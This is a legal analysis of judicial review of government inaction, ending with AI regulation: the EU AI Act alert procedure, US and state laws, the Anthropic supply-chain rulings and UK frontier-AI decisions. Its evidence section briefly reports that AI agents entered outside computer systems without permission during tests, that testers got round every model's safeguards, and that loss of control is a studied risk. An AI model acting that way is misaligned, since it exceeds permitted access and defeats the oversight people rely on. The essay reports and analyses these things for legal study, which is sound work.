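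EU law has a special action for failure to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act, and can sue if the institution has not stated its position within two months. Sweden brought such an action after the European Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for setting scientific criteria to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission said it was still assessing the impact of the options. The General Court ruled against the Commission in 2015 because the legislation set a clear deadline that did not depend on an impact assessment. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017.

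### Asking for action and challenging the refusal

If there is no deadline, a claimant can formally ask the authority to use a power it already has. If the authority refuses, it has made a decision and needs lawful reasons for it.

The classic English example is *Padfield* (1968). Dairy farmers in south-east England thought the national milk board paid them too little, and asked the agriculture minister to refer their complaint to a statutory committee. He refused, partly because he might have to act if the committee agreed with them. The House of Lords held that he could not use his discretion to frustrate the purpose of the Act, and told him to consider the complaint properly. He then referred it and the committee sided with the farmers, but the government still declined to give them what they wanted.

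American law gives interested people a right to petition an agency for a new rule, and the agency must briefly explain any refusal. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act required the agency to set standards for any air pollutant from cars that, in its judgement, contributed to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The EPA refused the petition in 2003, saying that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases and that using such a power would be unwise even if it had one. Massachusetts and others sued.

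The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Justice Stevens, for the majority, distinguished *Heckler* because refusals to make rules are rarer than refusals to enforce them, depend more on law, and come with a public explanation. Courts can therefore review refusals to make rules, though very deferentially. He held that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Act, so the EPA had the power to regulate them. Its policy reasons for waiting, such as the President's preference for voluntary programmes and the effect on climate negotiations, had nothing to do with whether the gases endangered anyone.

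The EPA had also pointed to scientific uncertainty. Stevens answered that some remaining uncertainty was irrelevant, because the only question under the Act was whether the agency knew enough to make a judgement about danger. If the uncertainty was too profound for the EPA to make that judgement, it "must say so". He required the agency to base its answer on the statute, but did not require it to find that the gases were dangerous.

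Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the Act specified what the EPA had to judge but not when. This is the best argument against the ruling, and it would be stronger under a statute that merely allowed an agency to regulate a danger. The majority could require the EPA to answer the scientific question because Congress had made the duty to regulate depend on the answer.

The EPA found in December 2009 that greenhouse gases endangered public health and welfare, and its first standards for cars followed in 2010, eleven years after the petition. On 12 February 2026 it rescinded the finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the Clean Air Act, on its best reading, does not authorise the agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The law firm Jackson Walker observes in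 *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* that the administration chose to argue about its legal authority instead of the science.

That choice matters because an agency with no power over a pollutant does not have to judge whether it is dangerous. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the EPA did have this power, so the repeal will be hard to defend unless the Court narrows or overrules that decision. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court. The repeal remains in force for now. On 5 October a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while a group of young people challenge it (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*).

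### Who may sue over a danger to everyone

A claimant also needs standing, the legal right to bring the case. English law requires a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which judges interpret generously. In *R (Hughes) v Kirklees Council* (2025), the council was selling two care homes and argued in the High Court that Brenda Hughes could challenge only the sale of the one she lived in. Judge Ward disagreed because the council had made a single decision about both homes, for the same reasons.

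In *Walton* (2012), a Scottish case about a bypass, Lord Reed said in the Supreme Court that a person may sometimes sue simply as a citizen, since otherwise nobody could challenge an unlawful act that affected everyone equally. Campaign groups with real knowledge of a subject usually have standing too, though the High Court has been stricter with groups that campaign on any subject. In 2022 it refused the Good Law Project standing on an equality claim about public appointments, but allowed the same claim by the Runnymede Trust, which specialises in racial equality.

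American federal courts require an injury that is concrete, particular to the claimant and actual or imminent. The defendant must have caused the injury, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. In *Massachusetts* the state qualified because it owned coastal land that it was losing to the rising sea. Chief Justice Roberts argued in dissent that global warming harms humanity at large, so the remedy sought would benefit the claimants no more than the general public. The majority accepted that many people shared the injury but thought the state's own loss was concrete enough. It also gave Massachusetts special consideration as a state.

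Private citizens have found it harder to sue over climate change. In 2025 a judge in Montana accepted that climate change was harming the young people who had challenged President Trump's energy orders, but he dismissed their case because he would have had to supervise an unworkable number of government decisions. An appeals court declined to revive the case in June 2026 (Ambarian, 2026, *Federal appeals court denies request to revive youth climate lawsuit*).

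A claimant who fears a future disaster can try to rely on statistics. In 2006 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, challenged an EPA rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person about a 1-in-200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer, and the group had nearly half a million members:

$$\frac{1}{200{,}000} \times 500{,}000 = 2.5$$

The D.C. Circuit let the group sue because the rule would probably cause cancer in two to four of its members. That reasoning fails for a catastrophe that would kill either everyone or no one. A 1-in-200,000 chance of such an event also means 2.5 expected deaths among half a million people, but almost certainly none of them will die from it. The Supreme Court cast doubt on even the cancer argument in 2009, when it refused to let a group rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member would be harmed.

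Individuals have the most difficulty getting standing in the EU courts. People can challenge a decision addressed to them, but they can usually challenge EU legislation only if it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji argued that EU emissions targets were too weak. The Court of Justice refused to hear the argument because climate change affects everyone in one way or another. Manufacturers can challenge the withdrawal of EU approval for their own product, which partly explains why they bring so many of the cases about precaution.

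EU law makes an exception for the environment. Recognised environmental groups can ask an institution to review its own measure and can challenge a refusal in court. Since 2023 ordinary people have been able to do the same if at least 4,000 of them, from five or more member states, act together. Someone worried about a danger outside environmental law has to persuade a government to sue, or bring a case in a national court and hope that it refers the question to the EU Court of Justice.

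### The islanders' negligence claim

Standing was not the obstacle in *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia* (2025). Pabai Pabai and Paul Kabai live on low islands in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, where rising seas are flooding land and graves. They sued the government for negligence, arguing that it should have set emissions targets based on the best available science.

Justice Wigney of the Federal Court agreed with much of their account. He found that the government had given no real or genuine consideration to the best available science when it set its emissions targets in 2015, 2020 and 2021. But he held that the law of negligence imposes no duty of care over such targets, because they are matters of core government policy. He also found that the islanders had not proved that the weak targets had caused their losses. He said that unless the law changed, people in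 their position would have to rely on protest and voting.

Judicial review can correct a failure to consider the science if a statute obliged ministers to consider it. A negligence claimant, by contrast, must establish a duty of care and prove that its breach caused the damage. Similarly, under English law, a minister does not owe compensation merely for making an unlawful decision.

### What happens after a claimant wins

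An authority that loses in court may still make the same decision again, as ministers did with arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found in 1990 that when American courts sent decisions back to agencies, challengers obtained major changes about 40 per cent of the time. In Australia, Robin Creyke and John McMillan reported in 2004 that about 60 per cent of successful claimants eventually got the result they wanted.

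English judges must also refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error. They can make an exception only for reasons of exceptional public interest. Brenda Hughes, who was in her early nineties and had advanced dementia, lost in the High Court because of this rule.

Kirklees Council decided in February 2025 to sell its two dementia homes. Officers told councillors that this would save £867,295 a year, assuming a private bed cost £852.69 a week. That figure was two financial years out of date. An updated figure would have been 10.7 per cent higher and reduced the saving to about £524,000. Judge Ward found it irrational to rely on the old figure, but thought the council would have sold the homes anyway to save half a million pounds a year. He refused permission for the claim.

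The Court of Appeal had warned judges applying the rule to look at how the error affected the decision the authority actually made, and not to predict what it would have done otherwise. Ward rightly called it "far from easy" to assess the effect without making the prediction. In *Dawes* the judge had refused to make a similar guess about the empty house, but there he would have had to decide disputed facts. Kirklees had published its figures and reasons, so Ward could at least do the calculation.

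Hughes appealed and lost again in March 2026, on a different ground. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal rejects challenge to decision by council to transfer care homes* quotes Lord Justice Zacaroli, who held that the old figure had not materially misled anyone. Councillors had seen it in earlier reports, and officers had warned them that the analysis used outdated values. The saving was still substantial, and the council had wider reasons for withdrawing from residential care. Because the court found no error by the council, it did not decide whether one would have mattered. Solicitors Journal's *Hughes v Kirklees Council* notes that the court extended a lenient reading of officers' reports from planning to other council decisions.

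The rule could seriously hinder someone who complains that a minister ignored a disputed risk, if the minister can show from documents from the time that other reasons were decisive. But a court might find an exceptional public interest more readily in a decision that put many lives at risk than in the sale of two care homes, which Ward treated as a common type of transaction.

American courts can send a faulty rule back to the agency but leave it in force, which is called remand without vacatur. They consider how serious the fault is and how much disruption removing the rule would cause. When the D.C. Circuit rejected the EPA's explanation for its fine-particle limit in 2009, it left the limit of 15 micrograms in place because a weak limit was better than none. The EPA did not tighten it to 12 until December 2012, nearly four years later. Critics complain that an agency has little reason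 to hurry while its rule stays in force. English judges have had an express power to delay the effect of a quashing order since 2022.

### Whether review improves decisions

British ministers increasingly blame the courts for delay. In the UK Government's letter to all ministers, *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (7 September 2026), Chancellor John Healey and two colleagues called judicial review "out of balance" in some instances. They told ministers to consult formally only when a statute or fairness required it or there was a good case for it, and to accept higher legal risk where they thought it justified. They also promised to limit legal challenges to all types of nationally significant infrastructure.

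The Attorney General's Office issued new instructions for government lawyers a day later. Under its *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (2026), a decision is "proper and constitutional" even if the government has more than a 70 per cent chance of losing in court, provided that a lawyer could properly put forward a tenable argument for it. Jonathan Jones, who once ran the Government Legal Department, doubts that the guidance will change lawyers' daily work much. But he points out in *New government, new legal risk guidance* that it also tells lawyers to advise on how likely anyone is to sue. A minister might conclude that an almost certainly unlawful act is acceptable if nobody can afford to challenge it.

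The letter gives no figures for the delay that judicial review causes. Legal challenges can hold up a railway or power station, and a developer may lose money even if the claim fails. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright warns that the number of claims is hard to interpret. More claims could mean that suing is too easy, that government is doing more, or that it is making more mistakes. An independent panel chaired by Lord Faulks examined the system in 2021. Law Gazette's *The attorney general has reheated Conservative attacks on judicial review* quotes its unanimous advice that ministers should "think long and hard" before curbing the courts' powers.

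Some evidence suggests that judicial review helps public bodies make better decisions. The Institute for Government argued in *Judicial review and policy making* that it improves policy, and Local Government Lawyer reported that barristers who regularly defend the government had seen it expose serious errors that ministers would have wanted to correct. In 2010, Lucinda Platt, Maurice Sunkin and Kerman Calvo tested the idea more directly by comparing legal challenges to English and Welsh councils with official ratings of the councils' performance, and found that ratings tended to improve after a rise in challenges. However, the ratings partly measured how well councils managed themselves, so some of the improvement may reflect better paperwork.

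Defensive paperwork is a burden, but its value depends on what officials write down. A paragraph added to protect the minister in court is of little use if nobody thought about the risk it describes. After losing in 2022, the department had to give its minister a table of expected savings from each climate policy, which showed him which policies mattered most. The new guidance itself states that a well-justified decision based on evidence may be safer from challenge.

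The guidance could help a minister who wants to restrict a dangerous product before the evidence is complete, because the minister can now accept a higher risk of losing a challenge by the manufacturer. But manufacturers have the money and motive to sue, which members of the public often lack when each would bear only a small share of a large danger. A minister who considers the likelihood of a challenge will therefore usually find it safer to do too little than too much. Fewer formal consultations would also give outside experts fewer opportunities to put their warnings on the minister's file.

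## The evidence of catastrophic AI risk and the AI laws that bring it before regulators

Evidence about AI matters most in court when a statute gives someone a power or duty to respond to it. The EU has such a statute. The US federal government has very little law of this kind, and a few US states have laws that place most of the duties on companies.

### The evidence on record

The broadest official source is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the more than 100 experts who wrote it, with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies. According to the report, several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's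 control and people have no clear way to regain it. The experts thought that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in relevant ways, and they disagreed about how likely loss of control was.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, often before release. In December 2025 it reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's dangerous abilities and how it behaved in tests. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission during tests.

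Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38 per cent. Both figures predate today's systems, and neither group had past cases to learn from. A minister could rationally prefer the lower figure, but even that would be alarming for almost any other hazard.

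Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths. He observes that people usually describe extinction from AI vaguely, without the steps that would lead to it from present systems. He sets out such steps for six kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control.

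This kind of work could make the evidence more useful in court, since the judges in *Pfizer* accepted an experiment that supported only one step in a causal chain. The 2026 incidents arguably support one step too, because they show that agents can act outside the limits people set. They do not show that an agent could prevent people from stopping it, which is a separate step and probably the most disputed one.

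### What the EU AI Act requires and what it permits

The AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The code of practice for these models covers catastrophic dangers, although the Act's definition does not mention catastrophe. Chin lists the code's four types of systemic risk as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

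The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The company can argue that its model does not present systemic risks despite exceeding this threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to this panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons, and it must concern a particular model, so a general fear about future AI would not qualify. The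 implementing regulation, as reproduced by Springlex (2025), also requires support from at least a simple majority of members, which would be 31 of the 60.

| Step | Who must act | Who may act |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a model above the threshold | The company, within two weeks | |
| Designating a model | | The Commission |
| Listing the models with systemic risk | The Commission | |
| Assessing and reducing the risks, and reporting serious incidents | The company | |
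| Sending an alert | | The scientific panel |
| Responding to an alert | | The Commission, after informing the board of national representatives |
| Obtaining information | The company, once asked | The Commission, by asking |
| Evaluating a model | | The AI Office, after consulting the board |
| Requiring safety measures, or restricting or recalling a model | | The Commission |
| Fining a company | | The Commission, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

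Most of the duties fall on companies rather than the Commission, which mostly has powers. It may require a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An alert can start the process, but the Commission needs more evidence before it can impose this requirement.

The Act also applies mainly to models that companies place on the EU market. If a company keeps a dangerous model for its own use, the Commission may have no power over it, even though the 2026 incidents involved agents that were still in testing.

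### Whether the Commission could ignore an alert

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. In the Act's introductory text, however, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (*Recital 163*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A recital helps a court interpret an unclear provision but cannot turn a power into a duty, so the panel cannot insist on an investigation.

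The duty of careful examination might still require the Commission to read the alert properly and decide what to do about it. The closest precedent is *Automec*, a 1992 competition case about a car dealer's complaint. The Court of First Instance held that the Commission did not have to investigate every complaint, but did have to examine carefully the facts and legal points that a complainant put to it. A reasoned alert from dozens of official experts seems to deserve at least as much attention.

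The Commission could rely instead on *Star Fruit* (1989), in which a banana trader wanted it to take France to court. The Court of Justice held that the Commission's discretion excluded any right for individuals to make it state a position. Star Fruit had no procedural rights under the law on suing member states, unlike complainants such as Automec under competition law. The AI Act falls somewhere between these two areas of law, because it gives the panel a formal role and requires it to justify its alerts, but does not expressly entitle it to a reply.

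*Automec* seems the better comparison, since a reasoned alert would serve little purpose if nobody had to consider it. On that view, the Commission would breach its duty if it left an alert unread, but not if it examined the alert and rationally decided that the model was safe enough. *Pfizer* suggests that if the Commission disagreed with the panel's science, it should give reasons of a similar scientific standard. But *Pfizer* concerned a full scientific opinion, and an alert needs only a reason for suspicion, so the Commission could argue that a shorter answer is enough.

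This argument would be difficult to bring to court. The panel is an advisory body with no evident right to sue the Commission, and a citizen would face the usual barriers to standing. A member state or the European Parliament could bring an action for failure to act, but would have to identify something the Commission was obliged to do. A company whose model the Commission restricted would have a much simpler case, because the decision would be addressed to it. The Commission therefore has more reason to fear a lawsuit for acting on an alert than for ignoring one.

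These powers are also new. The alert procedure has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. As of late November, the Commission does not seem to have announced any alert, fine or restriction under the systemic-risk rules, so it is unclear how readily it will use these powers.

### Why American courts have little to review

No US federal statute requires an agency to license the most capable AI models or to decide whether they are too dangerous. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the EPA had to answer the petitioners because the Clean Air Act required it to regulate dangerous pollutants from cars. Someone who petitioned a federal agency to restrict a dangerous AI model would have no equivalent provision to cite, and the agency could answer that Congress had never assigned it that task.

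Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for AI models. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political significance. They also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI.

The government has relied on voluntary arrangements instead. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

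The President's own decisions are even harder to review. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), a case about the census, the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a claimant cannot sue under the Act on the ground that the President ignored an important aspect of a problem. Courts can still review the agencies that carry out the President's instructions, and they can hear constitutional claims.

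### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress has imposed one direct duty to study catastrophic risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, requires the Homeland Security Secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment and report to Congress. They must repeat the report every ten years. Its subjects include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and accidental or intentional threats from emerging technologies.

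The research organisation RAND published the first assessment in October 2024 and chose AI as the emerging technology to examine. It found that AI could destabilise governments, economies and critical infrastructure, and might even cause humans to lose power over their own future. It also stressed how uncertain these judgements were.

The Act requires officials to inform themselves only every ten years, a long interval for a technology on which experts revise their views every few months. The purpose is mostly to prepare for a catastrophe, and officials must also plan how to look after the civilian population in one. The Act does not oblige them to regulate AI, or even to reconsider whether to regulate it when a new model appears.

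A court could perhaps order the Secretary to deliver a missing report, since a report with a deadline is the sort of discrete action that *Norton v. SUWA* allows judges to compel. It would probably not judge whether the report was adequate. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit declined to review the adequacy of a report that a statute required the Interior Secretary to send to Congress, which could object itself if dissatisfied.

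The assessment might be more useful as evidence. If an agency proposed a rule that affected advanced AI, a member of the public could submit RAND's findings in a comment. The agency would then have to address them if they bore on an important aspect of its decision.

### What state laws ask of officials

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

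State officials have fewer duties. The Act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers, but provides only that it "may" review reports from the public. The Office could therefore lawfully leave a letter unread even if an engineer outside the industry had written to report a serious danger. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The Office must provide a way to receive these summaries, but the Act does not seem to require it to assess them. From 2027 the Office must publish an annual report on the incidents, and another department must consider each year whether the Act's definitions need updating.

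New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure by developers. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them and report each year on their safety.

A California court can order an official to perform a clear legal duty, so it could probably order the Office to read a developer's incident reports if the Office had stopped reading them, but it could not easily tell the Office what to conclude. Neither state requires developers to get approval before they release a model, so officials make no decision at that point for a court to review.

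### Two rulings on one company

In 2026, federal judges applied arbitrary-and-capricious review to a decision about an AI company, but it was the company that brought the challenge. Anthropic's contracts barred the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The company said Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused.

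On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department's official justification, a four-page memorandum, followed the next business day. Its author, Emil Michael, had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

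In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set the designation aside in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The statute covered the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would do that, since openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process.

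Lin then applied the *State Farm* test and found the government's explanation implausible and contrary to the evidence. The statute required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but nothing showed that anyone had considered one, such as simply ending the contracts. Hegseth did not discuss alternatives in his notices to Congress either.

The government's reasons had also changed. In a sworn statement of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the danger from future updates. The day after the department finalised the designation, he had told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

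The government argued that its procedural mistakes had made no difference. Lin replied that an error is harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure or the decision. This test is better for claimants than the English rule under which Brenda Hughes lost in the High Court.

Lin rejected a separate claim that the President had exceeded his powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked constitutional authority for his directive. The President was not a party to the case, so she directed her orders at the agencies, which could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

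A month later the government won the other case, which concerned its decision to exclude Anthropic under a 2018 statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld that decision. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and that the majority did not require a bad motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough.

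According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Katsas found "ample support" for the department's view. He pointed to tasks Claude had refused, and thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

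The different wording of the statutes explains much of the difference between the results. The first required evidence of likely subversion, while the second required only a reasonable concern about how the product would work. The judges may also have differed over how far to trust the military. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it contrasted a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judicial interference "during an active military conflict".

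The appeal ruling may not be final. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

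Neither case concerned a regulator that had ignored a danger to the public, and Lin did not have to decide whether Anthropic was right about Claude's reliability. The rulings are more useful as a warning to a future regulator that wants to restrict an AI model. If Congress creates such a regulator, developers will be able to challenge its reasons in the same way, and a short memorandum written after the decision may not be enough to justify it. How much evidence the regulator needs will depend heavily on whether Congress requires proof of a danger or only a reasonable concern about one.

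## A UK minister deciding about frontier AI: the tests applied

British regulators have no equivalent of the European Commission's power to restrict or recall a dangerous AI model. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, they cannot test a system before its release or stop a release they think poses an unacceptable risk. A claimant worried about catastrophe therefore has to find some other decision to challenge.

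### The British position in December 2026

The government relies on existing regulators to oversee AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 with some responsibility for AI, none of them dedicated to it. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told Parliament in February that the "vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A health regulator can deal with a diagnostic tool in a hospital, for example, but nobody regulates how a company trains the model behind it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this approach back to 2018 and adds that the government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most advanced models but had not done so by July 2025.

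The AI Security Institute has no statutory powers, and developers deal with it voluntarily. It also depends on the goodwill of other governments. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the latest models, and that the Institute had resumed testing them by October. The Institute is part of central government, and Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) says that responsibility for it is moving to a new office serving the Prime Minister and the cabinet. Its staff are therefore officials in law, like the civil servants who briefed the energy secretary on carbon budgets, and a minister is not automatically taken to know what they know.

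In September the government declined to support a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill's sponsor, Alex Sobel, also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator on 14 September. The committee also recommended prohibiting, at least in some circumstances, the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence (Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*). The government's reply was due by 14 November (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*).

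In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. Ministers had yet to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of those services.

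The Institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. Burnham published the letter the next day and read its main conclusion to a committee of MPs. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico, says they also found no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would be enough for much more powerful systems.

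Burnham called the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human control a "dangerous tipping point". He set up a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 next year. His announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (10 Downing Street), promises to pass the cyber security bill but mentions no bill on developing frontier AI.

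### Emergency planning and economic growth

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 comes closest to a general British duty to assess catastrophic risk. It requires certain public bodies to assess the risk of an emergency from time to time and to keep plans for dealing with one. The Act defines an emergency by the damage it threatens, such as deaths or serious disruption to health services, transport, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. The duty can therefore cover a blackout whether a storm or an AI-enabled attack causes it.

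Most bodies that owe this duty are local or operational, such as councils, police forces, fire and ambulance services, and hospitals. Ministers owe it only for a few functions, including emergencies at sea and parts of public health. Birmingham City Council must therefore assess the risk of emergencies in its area, but the AI minister has no such duty for the country. The council can prepare shelters and generators for a blackout, but it has no control over the AI model that might cause one. Electricity companies and train operators have lesser duties to cooperate and share information.

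The same Act lets the government make sweeping emergency regulations, but only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. A letter about where AI development may lead would hardly meet that condition.

As a matter of policy, ministers assess national dangers through a classified assessment and its public version, the National Risk Register. No statute requires them to publish the register or to include AI in it. The 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic, or long-term, risk and gave no worst-case scenario for it, though it gave one for a pandemic. A claimant could use the register to show that the government knew AI was dangerous, but the government could use it to show that officials had considered the danger. If a later edition described a loss-of-control disaster and estimated the deaths, it would be much harder for a minister to decide a closely related question without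 considering that scenario.

The growth duty in the Deregulation Act 2015 weighs against restricting AI models. It requires many regulators to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth, and to consider the importance of acting only when necessary and in proportion. Since 2024 it has applied to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat, which regulate communications, energy and water. A regulator that restricted an AI model without considering growth would therefore breach an express duty. But if it allowed the model without considering loss of control, a claimant would have to show that another of the regulator's duties covered that danger, or prove that the decision was irrational.

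In practice the growth duty probably matters less than this comparison suggests. A regulator decides how much weight to give growth, and the government's statutory guidance says the duty is not meant to promote growth at the expense of necessary protections. The duty also does not apply to a minister deciding whether to introduce a bill. But it does show what Parliament has chosen to require. In July 2026, when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation, the minister mentioned a "regulation for growth Bill" in reply (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

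### Three hypothetical decisions

Suppose that ministers make the following decisions in December 2026:

- The AI minister decides not to introduce a bill on frontier AI.
- The AI minister publishes a strategy which concludes that existing regulators are sufficient to manage the risks of frontier AI.
- The Health Secretary approves an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to decide where to send ambulances throughout England.

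These decisions are hypothetical, and the answers below are analysis based on how courts have treated other subjects. British courts have so far dealt with automation mainly when the state used it. Sales (2025), a Supreme Court justice, cited two early cases in a lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*. One concerned facial recognition and the other Universal Credit paydays, and neither challenged a minister's policy on frontier AI. Sales expected judicial review to fill gaps where a country has no comprehensive AI law, but he was discussing governments' use of automated systems. A court could find it much harder to fill a gap in the regulation of private developers.

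| Question | No frontier-AI bill | Strategy relying on existing regulators | AI ambulance dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a court review the decision? | Almost certainly not | Yes, but with a light touch | Yes |
| Does a statute require the minister to consider the risk? | No | No | Partly: it covers discrimination and personal data, but not loss of control |
| Is the risk obviously material? | The court would not decide | Probably, at least since the Institute's letter | Yes |
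| Was the inquiry rational? | The court would not decide | Doubtful if nobody checked what the regulators can do | Only if someone competent tested the system |
| Must the briefing reveal disagreement among experts? | The court would not decide | Yes, if the conclusion depends on the disputed point | Yes, if it affects how safe the system seems |
| Must the minister give reasons for rejecting the Institute's advice? | No | No | No, but needs a rational basis for doing so |
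| Does Article 2 help the claimant? | No, because the Human Rights Act excludes a failure to legislate | Arguably, but the claim would probably fail | Possibly, with evidence of a serious defect in the service |

### The missing bill

The first claim would fail almost at once, because a judge would not interfere with a minister's choice about what to put before Parliament, as in Wheeler's case about the EU referendum. It would fail even if the minister had never opened the Institute's letter, or had promised a bill and changed his mind.

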